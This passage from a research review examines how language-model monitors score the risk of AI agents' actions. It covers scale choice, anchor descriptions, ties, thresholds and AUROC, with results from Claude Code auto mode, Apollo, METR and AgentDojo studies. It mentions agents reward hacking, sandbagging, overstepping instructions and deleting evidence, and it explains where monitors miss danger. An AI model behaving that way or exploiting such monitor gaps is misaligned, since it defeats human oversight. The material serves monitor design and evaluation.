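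Averaged over the other twelve ranges, 14.2% of the scores moved by more than 10 points. On the 0.74–1.48 range, 24.0% did. For the more familiar 0–10 and 0–100 scales, the published counts give about 10% each. Some of this movement is unavoidable because a whole-number step on the 0–5 scale is 20 points wide, so an answer worth 88 would become either 80 or 100. Kim and colleagues don't report how many scores would move if the model rated the same answer again on the same scale.

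Changing the scale affected scores more on tasks that need more judgment. In a comparison that added two more test sets, it moved an average of 19.9% of scores by more than 10 points when the model judged things like writing quality, compared with 11.8% when it checked answers that were clearly right or wrong. Risk ratings probably belong with the first group, since rating an action's risk requires weighing several facts.

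Scores shifted most in a separate test of the range's endpoints. The last column of the table shows how many scores moved by more than 10 points compared with a 0–100 scale, averaged over six test sets.

| Range | Most common score | Its share | The same score out of 100 | Moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0–7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 | 16.0% |
| 6.2–7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 | 81.5% |
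| 3.0–4.0 | 4.0 | 77.0% | 100 | 15.9% |
| 3.7–4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 | 59.2% |
| 1.3–2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 | 12.1% |
| 3.33–4.07 | 4.07 | 38.9% | 100 | 12.4% |

The model usually gave a score of 7.0 on two equally wide scales, 6.0–7.0 and 6.2–7.2, although 7.0 is the top score only on the first. It had probably judged most of these answers to be excellent both times, but converting the scores to a 0–100 scale turned each 7.0 on the second scale into an 80.

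An unusual maximum doesn't always lead the model to choose a lower score. On the 3.33–4.07 scale, the most common score was the maximum, 4.07. A preference for round numbers also doesn't explain why the model preferred 4.6 to 4.7 on the 3.7–4.7 scale, since 4.6 is no rounder.

The method for counting shifts misses some cases and exaggerates others. On the 3.33–4.07 range, a model that writes 4.0 instead of 4.07 loses 9.5 points after conversion, which isn't counted as a shift because only moves of more than 10 points are.

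On the 6.2–7.2 range, writing 7.0 moves a score by exactly 20 points. Kim and colleagues report that 57.7% of the scores on this range moved by more than 20 points, which is close to the share of 7.0s. Computers store most decimals with tiny errors, so the software may have counted moves of exactly 20 as slightly more than 20. The scores cluster at 7.0 whether or not this happened.

Changing the range affected some models' scores far more than others'. On science and math questions, Kim and colleagues compared seventeen models' scores on the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 ranges. Only 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models' scores were usually steadier, though Qwen3-8B's were steadier than Qwen3-32B's. The language of the instructions also affected how many scores moved. When GPT-5-mini graded programming answers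 on the 0.74–1.48 range, the share that moved rose from 19.4% with English instructions to 47.4% with Korean ones.

GPT-5-mini graded the work of eight models on six ranges, and the shifts in scores did not change the models' order by average score for either math problems or general requests. On the general requests, the 0.74–1.48 range lowered the averages by 9.8 points. A drop like that can leave a ranking of averages over hundreds of answers unchanged, but it may still cause errors in a risk check with a fixed threshold. The check decides about one action at a time, and some dangerous actions may score so close to the threshold that a small drop would put them below it.

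### Two attempted fixes

Kim and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. In one, they listed every permitted score, such as 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. In the other, they told the model to use the highest number for a perfect answer, the lowest for a completely wrong one, and the numbers in between for partly correct ones. The table shows how many scores on the 6.2–7.2 range differed from the 0–5 scores by more than 10 points.

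| Task | Original prompt | List of permitted scores | Ends explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| Programming | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| Following instructions | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| General requests | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

The list helped with math but did little for general requests, even though the prompt included 7.2 among the options. Explaining what the ends of the scale meant helped much more, especially where an answer could be completely right.

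The fix may partly explain the remaining differences on general requests, because the added sentence changes what the top score means as well as drawing attention to it. The new prompt reserves the top score for a perfect answer, while the 0–5 prompt used for comparison had no such rule. A model could reasonably give an excellent but imperfect essay a 5 under the old prompt and less than 7.2 under the new one.

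The same could happen in a risk check. If the prompt reserves 100 for "certain, permanent disaster", a model may give 85 to the deletion of a live database because a backup might exist. The model would be more likely to give 100 if the prompt defined that score as "could destroy live data".

### Raising the bottom of the scale

Dai and Wang also raised the bottom of the confidence scale to 20, 40 or 60 while keeping the top at 100. On the 60–100 scale, for instance, 60 meant no confidence. Raising the bottom to 20 made no significant difference for any model. On the 60–100 scale, efficiency fell sharply for all six main models, for example from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B.

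A model could respond to the new bottom of the scale in two simple ways. It could rescale its ratings so that they covered the same share of the new scale as of the old one. Or it could give the same numbers as before, which would cover two and a half times the share because the new scale is 40 points wide instead of 100.

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-30B both used a smaller share of the scale when it started at 60 instead of 0. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered 12.4% of the 0–100 scale, or about 12 points, but only 7.2% of the 60–100 scale, or about 3 points. Qwen3-30B's range shrank from about 8 points to about 1. Starting the scale at 60 seems to have pushed the models' ratings toward the top, which left less room to separate good answers from bad ones.

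The cutoff may explain part of the fall in efficiency. A rating of 95 converts to 0.95 on the 0–100 scale, 0.92 on the 40–100 scale and 0.875 on the 60–100 scale. With a cutoff of 0.9, it counts as high confidence on the first two scales but low confidence on the third. But GPT-5.2's efficiency had already fallen to 0.81 on the 40–100 scale, where 95 still counted as high confidence, so the cutoff can't explain the whole fall.

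Because most actions are harmless, raising the bottom of a risk scale would change the numbers used most often. None of these studies tested that change. Starting a risk scale at 0 has another advantage, because 0 already suggests no danger.

### Describing each level

The three prompts in the toxicity experiment are the best available test of anchor descriptions on something close to harm. The base prompt gave the task and the scale. The short prompt added fuller instructions and three scored examples, but described only the two ends of the scale. The long prompt described every level and added scoring principles, step-by-step instructions and more examples.

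| Prompt | Average offset in points | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Short | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Long | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Most of the improvement in the error came with the long prompt. The improvement in the offset came largely from the −3 to 3 scale, where a description makes it clear that 0 doesn't mean harmless. Excluding that scale, the offset was 0.14 with the base prompt, 0.10 with the short one and 0.11 with the long one. The effect on the error depended much less on that scale.

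The long prompt changed several things at once, so the descriptions may not have caused the improvement. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also included examples, choosing ones whose average human rating was close to a whole number and on which people largely agreed. Those examples show a model how strictly people use each level. In the study of clock drawings, adding only scored examples more than doubled GPT-5's use of the top score for the drawings that deserved it. An experiment that added only the descriptions would show how much they contribute.

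Longer instructions can also shift a model's threshold for choosing between two answers without making it better at telling cases apart. In a second task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the same ten models judge whether answers to very difficult questions were correct, and gave them the true answers. Each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts.

With the base prompt, the models wrongly accepted about 330 answers and wrongly rejected about 76. With the long prompt, they wrongly accepted about 249 and wrongly rejected about 226. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.6% to 96.0%. The long prompt included the rule that one critical error makes a whole response false, so stricter grading was to be expected. These counts are approximate because the researchers based most of the correct verdicts on agreement among the models.

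A detailed policy for a risk reviewer could have the same effect. If any access to a password counts as high risk under the policy, the reviewer will probably stop more thefts and also more routine logins. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed theft does compared with a blocked login.

Even when every level is described, models may interpret the levels differently than people do. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three ordinary language models and two decision models the same written criteria for grading essays, conversations and answers. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

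On all seven sets of material with ordered levels, the models agreed with one another more than with the people. On six of the seven, all three language models gave lower levels on average than the people did. The people may have followed habits that the written criteria don't mention, such as forgiving small mistakes in a learner's essay. They had also read different instructions, because Rao and Callison-Burch rewrote the criteria for the models.

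On the learners' essays, the three language models chose the same level as the human label only 14% to 30% of the time. This understates how well the models did, because of how the labels were rounded. Each label was the average of the human ratings, and for 46.8% of the labels that average fell halfway between two levels and was rounded up. If one person gave an essay a 3 and another gave it a 4, the label was 4, and a model that chose 3 was counted as wrong.

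Given the same descriptions, Perplexity's Decider, one of the decision models, matched 47% of the labels. So the text of a rubric doesn't determine the scores by itself, and a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another model given the same rubric.

A vague description can also bring back the problem it is meant to solve. If a rubric defines 50 as "some damage" and 75 as "serious damage", the model still has to decide how much damage is serious, much as it has to decide what "unlikely" means. If the description is "deletes files that have no backup", the model can look up whether a backup exists. If it then gives the wrong score, the developer can check whether it missed the backup or ignored the rule.

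### Whether anchors create new clusters

A developer who wants a 0–100 risk score might describe only five points on the scale. The following rubric is invented:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 | Reads files inside the project and changes nothing |
| 25 | Changes something that the agent can restore by itself |
| 50 | Causes a loss that a person can repair from a backup |
| 75 | Permanently destroys one user's work |
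| 100 | Permanently destroys live customer data or leaks it |

The rubric may make the scores easier to interpret, but it also gives the model five numbers to copy. If the model writes only those five, the scale has at most five effective levels, and usually fewer. Suppose 70% of an agent's actions score 0, 20% score 25, 7% score 50, 2% score 75 and 1% score 100. D2 is then

1 / (0.70² + 0.20² + 0.07² + 0.02² + 0.01²) ≈ 1.9

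Two results suggest that models would copy the numbers. When Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give 7.2 to a perfect answer, it gave that score to 95.4% of the math answers, although 7.0 had been its most common score on that range. A description can therefore lead a model to give a score it would otherwise avoid. In the Thai bar exam study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only the midpoints of the ranges in its grading rules, so a model may favor a number even if the rules don't mention it.

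Neither result is about a 0–100 risk rubric, and this rubric attaches its descriptions to numbers that models tend to favor anyway. A cluster of scores at 50 could therefore come from the description or from a preference for the number. To test this, a researcher could keep the five descriptions and move them to 0, 23, 48, 73 and 100. If the clusters moved to 23, 48 and 73, the descriptions would be attracting the scores. If they stayed at 25, 50 and 75, the preference for those numbers would be stronger than the effect of the descriptions.

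A new cluster may be what the developer wants, for example when two commands tie at 50 because both cause a loss that a person can repair from a backup. But clusters limit which threshold changes have an effect. If scores fall only at the five anchors, every threshold from 51 to 75 stops the same actions. To stop only some of the actions scored 50, the developer would have to add a level that separates them, for example by whether the repair takes minutes or days.

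### Choosing a scale for its purpose

The clearest result across these comparisons is that models handled a scale badly when it ended just above a favored number, started at 60, or used zero to mean something other than "none." Among ordinary scales that start at 0 or 1, the differences were smaller and depended on what the researchers measured.

| Purpose | What the comparisons suggest |
|---|---|
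| People will read the scores and take them at face value | 0–5 with decimals agreed best with people, but 0–100 was almost as good |
| Software will use the scores to separate two kinds of case | 0–20 did best for confidence, though some of the published figures conflict |
| Someone will compare averages over many cases | The order survived even odd ranges, at least for eight models of quite different quality |
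| The developer wants to explain each decision | A few levels with checkable descriptions, at the cost of more ties |

Gondara and colleagues found that longer scales help software select the best of several answers because they produce fewer ties. Fewer ties help less when a reviewer only has to stop or allow a command.

Converting an old threshold to a new scale by arithmetic is risky. When GPT-5-mini's scores for answers to general requests were rescaled to 100 points, they averaged 97.4 on the 0–5 scale and 93.3 on both the 0–10 and 0–100 scales. The developer who moved from 1–5 to 0–100 could instead have the model rate a few hundred past actions, including some dangerous ones, on both scales. If the actions that used to score 4 now mostly score 70, the converted threshold of 75 would let most of them run.

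## Whether the scores separate benign from dangerous actions

A developer can correct some artifacts of how a model uses the scale by moving the threshold. Ties are harder to correct, because two actions with the same score fall on the same side of every threshold.

Suppose three actions deserve risk scores of 20, 60 and 90, and the software stops anything rated 80 or higher. A reviewer that compresses its scores by halving their distance from 50 rates the actions 35, 55 and 70. The software then stops none of them, but lowering the threshold to 70 would stop only the third. If a reviewer instead rates both the second and third actions 60, no threshold can stop only the third. Converting the scores doesn't help either, because any formula that turns the third action's 60 into an 80 does the same to the second's.

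AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes it as a measure of potential predictive ability. A proof in *proxymate* (2026) shows that AUROC stays the same under any conversion that keeps higher scores higher, but can change if the conversion merges different scores.

| Artifact | Effect on the order of actions | What helps |
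|---|---|---|
| Severity offset | None, except where scores pile up at an end of the scale | A different threshold |
| Compression | None, unless rounding then merges scores | A different threshold |
| Clustering on a few numbers | Creates ties | New information about the tied actions |
| Consistently writing "medium" where people would write "high" | None | A lower cutoff |
| Using "high" sometimes for likely harm and sometimes for large harm | Can reverse the order | A clearer definition of risk |

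Compression and clustering together make actions harder to tell apart than either does alone. A model that rounds to multiples of 5 normally gives the same score to actions whose true risks are within about 5 points of each other. If its scores are also compressed with a slope of 0.5, that range doubles to about 10 points. For example, true risks of 56 and 64 become 53 and 57, and both round to 55.

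An offset between two models' scores can also put actions in the wrong order when a company combines the scores in one queue. Suppose one model rates a benign action 20 and a dangerous one 50, while a second model's scores run 40 points higher, at 60 for a benign action and 90 for a dangerous one. Each model has an AUROC of 1 on its own. In the combined queue, the AUROC falls to 0.75 because the first model's dangerous action scores below the second model's benign one.

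### Three scores and two useful thresholds

The next example uses invented figures for a model that writes only three numbers on a 0–100 scale.

| Score | Share of benign actions | Share of dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80% | 10% |
| 65 | 17% | 30% |
| 85 | 3% | 60% |

A dangerous action outscores a benign one if it scores 85 and the benign one scores less, or if it scores 65 and the benign one scores 15:

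0.60 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.822

The two actions tie if both have the same score:

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.17 + 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.149

AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is 0.822 + 0.149 / 2, or about 0.90.

That seems good, but the developer has few thresholds to choose from. The last two columns of the table are based on the assumption that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous.

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Dangerous actions caught |
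|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 100% | 100% | 9,990 | 10 |
| 16 to 65 | 20% | 90% | about 2,000 | 9 |
| 66 to 85 | 3% | 60% | about 300 | 6 |
| 86 to 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Apart from thresholds that stop every action or none, the only options are 85 and 65. At 85, about one alarm in 51 is for a dangerous action. Lowering the threshold to 65 catches three more dangerous actions but adds about 1,700 false alarms.

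If people can check only 100 alarms, they have to pick 100 at random from the roughly 306 actions that tie at 85. On average, they would find two of the ten dangerous actions. Six of the ten are in the tie, and a model that ranked the tied actions correctly would let people find all six, even if its scores for all other actions were unchanged.

A second reviewer could have the same AUROC and be far more useful. Suppose it answers only yes or no, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 80%. Its AUROC is also about 0.90, but on the same 10,000 actions it would raise about 10 false alarms and catch 8 dangerous actions. AUROC weights every pair of a benign and a dangerous action equally, but the performance of a system that watches for rare dangers depends mostly on the few benign actions with the highest scores.

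Danger may be even rarer in practice than in this example. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert, many because staff were testing the system, and no real session triggered the highest level. A monitor with a 3% false alarm rate would have raised about 300,000 false alarms for every 10 million sessions.

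A monitor with a very high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI systems, had language models look for misbehavior in records of agents working on software and research tasks. The best AUROC was 0.96 for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and 0.91 for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the cases. If 10 sessions in 10,000 contained such behavior, these monitors would catch 8 or 9 of them and raise about 500 false alarms.

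### The same example with labels

If the model writes "low" instead of 15, "medium" instead of 65 and "high" instead of 85, all the rates stay the same. Under the default OpenHands policy, which pauses only HIGH and UNKNOWN actions, the system would catch 6 of the 10 dangerous actions and raise about 300 false alarms. With the cutoff at MEDIUM, it would catch 9 and raise about 2,000 false alarms.

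The rates change if the model attaches its labels differently. The table keeps the same three groups of actions, named by their previous scores.

| Label for the 15s | Label for the 65s | Label for the 85s | AUROC | Available choices (false alarms, detection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Medium | High | 0.90 | 3%, 60% or 20%, 90% |
| Low | High | High | 0.85 | 20%, 90% |
| Low | Low | High | 0.79 | 3%, 60% |
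| Low | Low | Medium | 0.79 | 3%, 60% |

The last two rows have the same AUROC, but in the last one a policy that stops only actions labeled "high" would stop nothing. Lowering the cutoff to "medium" would fix that, but it would not restore the difference between the 15s and the 65s, because the model now labels both "low".

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) provides real figures for three risk levels. They come from a probe, a small program that reads a language model's internal activity, rather than from asking a model for a label. The researchers trained the probe to predict whether the next tool call would be low, medium or high risk. The table uses the results for GPT-OSS and treats low-risk calls as benign and high-risk calls as dangerous.

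| Cutoff | False alarms among 876 low-risk calls | Caught among 69 high-risk calls |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18 (2.1%) | 49 (71%) |
| Medium | 58 (6.6%) | 52 (75%) |

Lowering the cutoff more than tripled the false alarms and caught only three more high-risk calls. The 17 it still missed were labelled "low", so a cutoff low enough to catch them would stop every call. The AUROC for these two groups works out to about 0.86.

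The probe's overall accuracy was 90.3%, only 1.5 percentage points higher than a program that always answered "low" would have scored. Such a program would have been right 88.8% of the time, because 876 of the 987 calls were low risk.

### What ties cost in images and video

*A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (Song and Lee, 2026) measures how much ties hurt detection, using images and video instead of agents' actions. Four small models that accept images looked for defects in photographs and unusual events in video, answering on seven scales that ranged from yes or no to 91 possible values. Song and Lee scored each case twice from the same output, once with the model's most probable answer and once with the probability-weighted average that Wang and colleagues also used.

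Using the weighted average instead of the most probable answer raised the mean AUROC across models and scales from 0.63 to 0.83 on one set of photographs and from 0.77 to 0.85 on surveillance video. The difference mattered most at low false alarm rates. With false alarms limited to 1%, the weighted average raised the detection rate from 35% to 61% on another set of photographs and from 1% to 16% on the surveillance video.

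Song and Lee then kept the order of the written answers and used the probabilities only to break ties. This closed at least 95% of the average gap on every set of images and videos, so nearly all of the loss came from ties. For yes-or-no answers, even the best possible cutoff on the model's probability of "yes", chosen using the correct labels, produced two-level scores that did worse than the weighted average in all 16 combinations of model and test set.

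Longer scales reduced the number of ties, but on the 91-value scale the models used only 13.5 different values on average for the surveillance video. Having more different scores also doesn't always separate benign from dangerous actions better. Storing one model's probabilities more precisely raised the number of different scores from 137 to 65,885, but AUROC rose only from 0.8526 to 0.8527 because the extra digits added almost no useful information for ranking the cases.

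Probabilities could help with agents in the same way. *Trust No Tool* (2026) describes a model that is trained to check tool calls and compares the probabilities of the labels "low_risk" and "high_risk". The software rejects a call when the share for "high_risk" reaches a threshold, so developers can choose almost any cutoff even with only two labels. This may work less well for a model that explains its reasoning first, since Wang and colleagues found that written reasoning concentrates the probabilities on one score.

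### Asking again about the flagged actions

Another way to separate tied actions is to review them a second time, as Anthropic does in Claude Code's auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that first gives a single yes or no on whether to block an action, and is instructed to lean toward blocking. If the answer is yes, the same model reviews the action again, this time reasoning step by step. The table applies the published rates to 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous.

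| Stage | False alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 8.5% | 93.4% | about 850 | 9.3 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 83% | about 40 | 8.3 |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but misses about one more dangerous action in ten. It separates the flagged actions by producing new information, because they all had the same yes-or-no answer and no threshold on that answer could tell them apart.

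Anthropic tested only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, so the measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the full process missed 5.7%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The misses therefore don't seem to come from how the model uses a scale. A finer risk score would not correct this mistake about permission, though a separate rating of the user's authorization might make it easier to find.

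Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested, including in a study with 1,053 paid testers. These results compare the whole system with people clicking through requests, so they don't show how good the classifier's individual decisions are.

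### Severity scores for coding agents

The most direct evidence on graded scores comes from Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026). Apollo, an AI safety organization, had 16 models rate 2,904 records of coding sessions from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). The researchers used a language model to insert five kinds of failure into real sessions: exposed passwords and keys, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions, and wider safety or security problems. They told each rating model which kind of failure to look for and gave it a description of every severity level.

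The reference scores came from a longer process in which several models were told about the inserted failure and then rated and reviewed each session. Apollo adjusted this process until its scores matched the researchers' judgment in 99 of 100 sessions. The reference scores still come from language models, so a model could do well by making the same errors.

Claude Opus 4.8 ordered the sessions best, reaching a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference. With their built-in reasoning turned off, Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 both reached 0.89, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.4 Mini, 0.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Turning reasoning on helped the small models most.

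Models with similar rankings differed in how severe their scores were. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score high and the Claude models low. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 usually gave higher scores than the other models on the same session, but their scores averaged at or below the reference. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored moderate and severe failures too low.

Two sessions that Apollo describes in detail show how these differences affect a threshold. In one, the user asked for a bug fix and tests, and the agent ran a full production process that changed live data. In the other, the agent saved a website token that was public by design.

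| Model | Unauthorized production run (reference 8) | Public token (reference 2) | Thresholds that stop only the production run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 | 2 to 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 to 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
| Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 | None |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | None |

A threshold of 7 would miss the production run when Opus 4.8 scores it, even though that model had the best overall ranking. A threshold of 5 would catch the run with Opus but not with Sonnet 4.6, which gave both sessions a 2. Sonnet 4.6 noticed that the agent had exceeded its instructions but discounted the harm because the run had succeeded. GPT-5.5 gave both sessions a 7 because it treated the public token as a serious leak. Both ties therefore seem to come from how the models judged harm, not from a preference for the numbers 2 and 7.

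The kind of failure also mattered. A follow-up, Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), gives figures for three models, with their built-in reasoning turned off, on 1,094 sessions. The last column shows the average distance from the reference score.

| Failure | Rank correlation, Sonnet 4.6 | Rank correlation, GPT-5.4 | Rank correlation, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average error of the three, in points |
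|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted deletions | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Exposed personal data | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Exposed passwords and keys | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Ignored instructions | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 1.16 |
| Safety and security problems | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.36 |

Deletions may be the easiest to judge because the command usually shows what the agent destroyed. A model judging whether an agent ignored an instruction has to compare the agent's actions with everything the user said earlier. A single threshold for all five kinds of failure would probably produce a different false alarm rate for each.

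These studies don't report AUROC or detection rates, and Apollo recommends no threshold. A rank correlation counts mistakes anywhere on the scale, so a model could score well and still often confuse harmless sessions with slightly harmful ones. The researchers also built the test from inserted failures, so the results can't show how many alarms a model would raise on a normal day's work. Only 45 of the 2,904 sessions had a reference score of 10.

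The follow-up study also tested which parts of a prompt affect the order of the scores and which affect only their level. Removing the anchor descriptions for the ten severity levels increased the average error by 0.084 points but changed the rank correlation by only 0.003, which is within the noise. Removing the instruction to reason through the session in writing increased the error by 0.254 points and lowered the correlation by 0.073. So a developer who rewrites a severity rubric may need a new threshold even if the ranking hardly changes. Apollo cautions that the reference scores relied on the same rubric, so larger errors without it are unsurprising.

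Chally and Jenish (2026) found in *Monitoring Untrusted Cyber-Offense Agents* that the way developers ask for a score can change the lowest false alarm rate they can achieve.

Averaging several models' scores can break ties because the averages include fractions. If one model rates two sessions 7 and another rates them 6 and 8, the averages are 6.5 and 7.5. In Apollo Research's first study, the average of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for Opus alone. The researchers picked the best combination using the same sessions they tested it on, so the true gain may be smaller. Asking one model repeatedly helped less, because it averages out random errors but not the model's bias.

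### Levels based on what the agent did

Scores may be easier to check if each level describes an effect that the session record can confirm. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, defines seven levels this way:

| Level | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing harmful, or only the user's own task |
| L1 | Attempted something harmful, but a control blocked it |
| L2 | Completed a reversible action that affected only the user |
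| L3 | Completed an irreversible action that affected only the user |
| L4 | Affected another person, an outside address or shared data |
| L5 | Gave someone new access or expanded its own |
| L6 | Completed a chain of harmful actions of increasing severity |

Owiredu-Ashley ran agents in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, a calendar and files, where attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. A program assigned each session a level by applying fixed rules to the actions that advanced the attacker's goal. Three language models then rated 188 of the sessions from a plain log of the agent's actions, without access to the program's levels.

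| Model | Same level as the program | Average offset in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | +0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | +0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | +0.30 |

The models also agreed closely with one another, at 0.91 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. But the sample tests only part of the scale. By the published counts, 94 sessions were L0, 79 were L4, 11 were L3, three were L6, one was L5, and none were L1 or L2. This spread is equivalent to about 2.3 equally used levels. The high agreement therefore mainly shows that the models could tell harmless sessions from ones in which the agent sent something to an outsider.

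The upward offsets came mostly from false alarms. All three models rated some harmless sessions L4 because they treated an ordinary message to an outside address as part of an attack. Opus 4.8 also raised some harmless sessions to L2. Half of the sampled sessions were harmful, so these errors look less serious here than they would among thousands of ordinary sessions.

All three models rated every L6 session as L4. Owiredu-Ashley calls this a shared blind spot for escalating chains, such as sending private data to an attacker and then deleting the evidence. The finding is tentative because there were only three L6 sessions, and the instructions may explain it. The prompt asked the models to score the single worst outcome the agent caused. In the paper's table of tools, sending data to an outsider is L4 and deleting an email is L3, so this chain falls in severity instead of rising, and L4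 is a reasonable score under those rules.

The mistake also has no effect on a system that stops everything at L4 or above, but it would matter to a company that sends only L6 cases to its emergency team. It could matter more in a live check that rates each action separately, because several steps might each score just below the threshold but together do serious harm.

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, keep a running total of an agent's risk against a budget for its whole task. Rules and a language model together assign each step a risk score, and the system compares the next action's possible risk, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, against what remains of the budget.

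Compression does more harm when scores are added up than when actions are judged one at a time. Suppose listing a folder has a true risk of 5 and deleting a live database has a true risk of 90. Five listings add up to 25, well below the deletion. If a model compresses its scores toward 50 with a slope of 0.5, each listing scores 27.5 and the deletion scores 70. The five listings now add up to 137.5, almost twice the deletion's score, even though the model still ranks the individual actions correctly.

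A model's ratings can also be close to people's without separating benign from dangerous actions well. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people and a language model rated the risk of agents' tool calls from 0 (likely severe risk) to 3 (certainly no risk). The model's rating was within one level of the human rating 96.7% of the time. But a model that always answered 2 would be within one level of every human rating except 0, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

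### A model trained to give graded scores

Most of these experiments gave a general-purpose language model a scale in the prompt. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to rate the harmfulness of content from 0 to 100. The content was users' requests and chatbots' replies, so this is evidence about text rather than agents' actions.

Public collections of harmful text usually have only a safe or unsafe label for each item. Ding and colleagues therefore had a stronger language model score the items using a rubric with five bands, each 20 points wide. They then adjusted the scores so that safe items fell within 0–40 and unsafe items within 40–100. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the scores and explanations, then trained it further by rewarding scores close to the target.

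The researchers tested the model under three policies. The strict policy bans even mildly harmful content, the moderate one allows mild harm, and the loose one bans only serious harm. They compared thresholds taken from the rubric with thresholds tuned on separate labeled examples. The table gives the F1 score, which is 100% if a system catches every harmful item without false alarms.

| Policy | Rubric threshold | Requests, rubric threshold | Requests, tuned threshold | Replies, rubric threshold | Replies, tuned threshold |
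|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 80.6% | 84.0% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Moderate | 40 | 83.6% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Loose | 60 | 76.6% | 78.3% | 77.0% | 82.4% |

For replies under the loose policy, moving the threshold from 60 raised F1 by more than 5 percentage points without changing the scores, so the model had ranked those replies better than its results at 60 showed. Under the moderate policy, tuning the threshold made the results slightly worse, because the best threshold for the separate examples wasn't quite the best one for the test.

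Tuning the threshold can't help if the scores don't separate harmful items from harmless ones. Under the strict policy, half of the test items were harmful, so a system that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7%. LlamaGuard3, an older moderation model, scored 66.67% on both requests and replies after the researchers tuned its threshold, so it seems that no threshold did better than flagging everything.

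FlexGuard's average F1 with tuned thresholds was 81.8% for requests and 80.3% for replies. GPT-5, which received separate instructions for each policy and answered only safe or unsafe, averaged 73.3% and 77.4%. The longer scale helped FlexGuard only when the scores contained real information about severity. Ding and colleagues also trained a version on random scores from 0 to 100, mostly low for safe items and mostly high for unsafe ones. It averaged 64.6% on requests, about the same as a version trained only on safe and unsafe labels, and did worse on replies.

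A developer could train a risk reviewer for agents in a similar way, but the F1 scores don't show how it would perform when danger is rare. Under each policy, at least a quarter of the test items were harmful, whereas only one action in a thousand was dangerous in the earlier example.

### Which claims researchers have tested on actions

Some claims about risk scores now have evidence from agents' actions. Others still depend on how models rate confidence, essays, drawings or isolated words.

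| Claim | Tested on agents' actions? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models differ in how severe their scores are | Yes, on coding sessions | Essays |
| Severity descriptions change the level of scores more than their order | Yes, but the reference scores used the same descriptions | Toxicity ratings, for the level of scores |
| Written reasoning improves the order of scores | Yes, on coding sessions | Mixed results for pairs of answers |
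| Scores move toward the middle of the scale | Partly, since Apollo notes that models can overrate mild failures and underrate severe ones | Drawings, some essays and medical cases |
| Models favor multiples of 5 on a 0–100 scale | No | Confidence and answer quality |
| A 0–20 scale separates cases better than a 0–100 scale | No | Confidence |
| Using probabilities to break ties improves detection | No | Images, video and pairs of answers |
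| A model's risk labels and its numbers disagree | No | Confidence |

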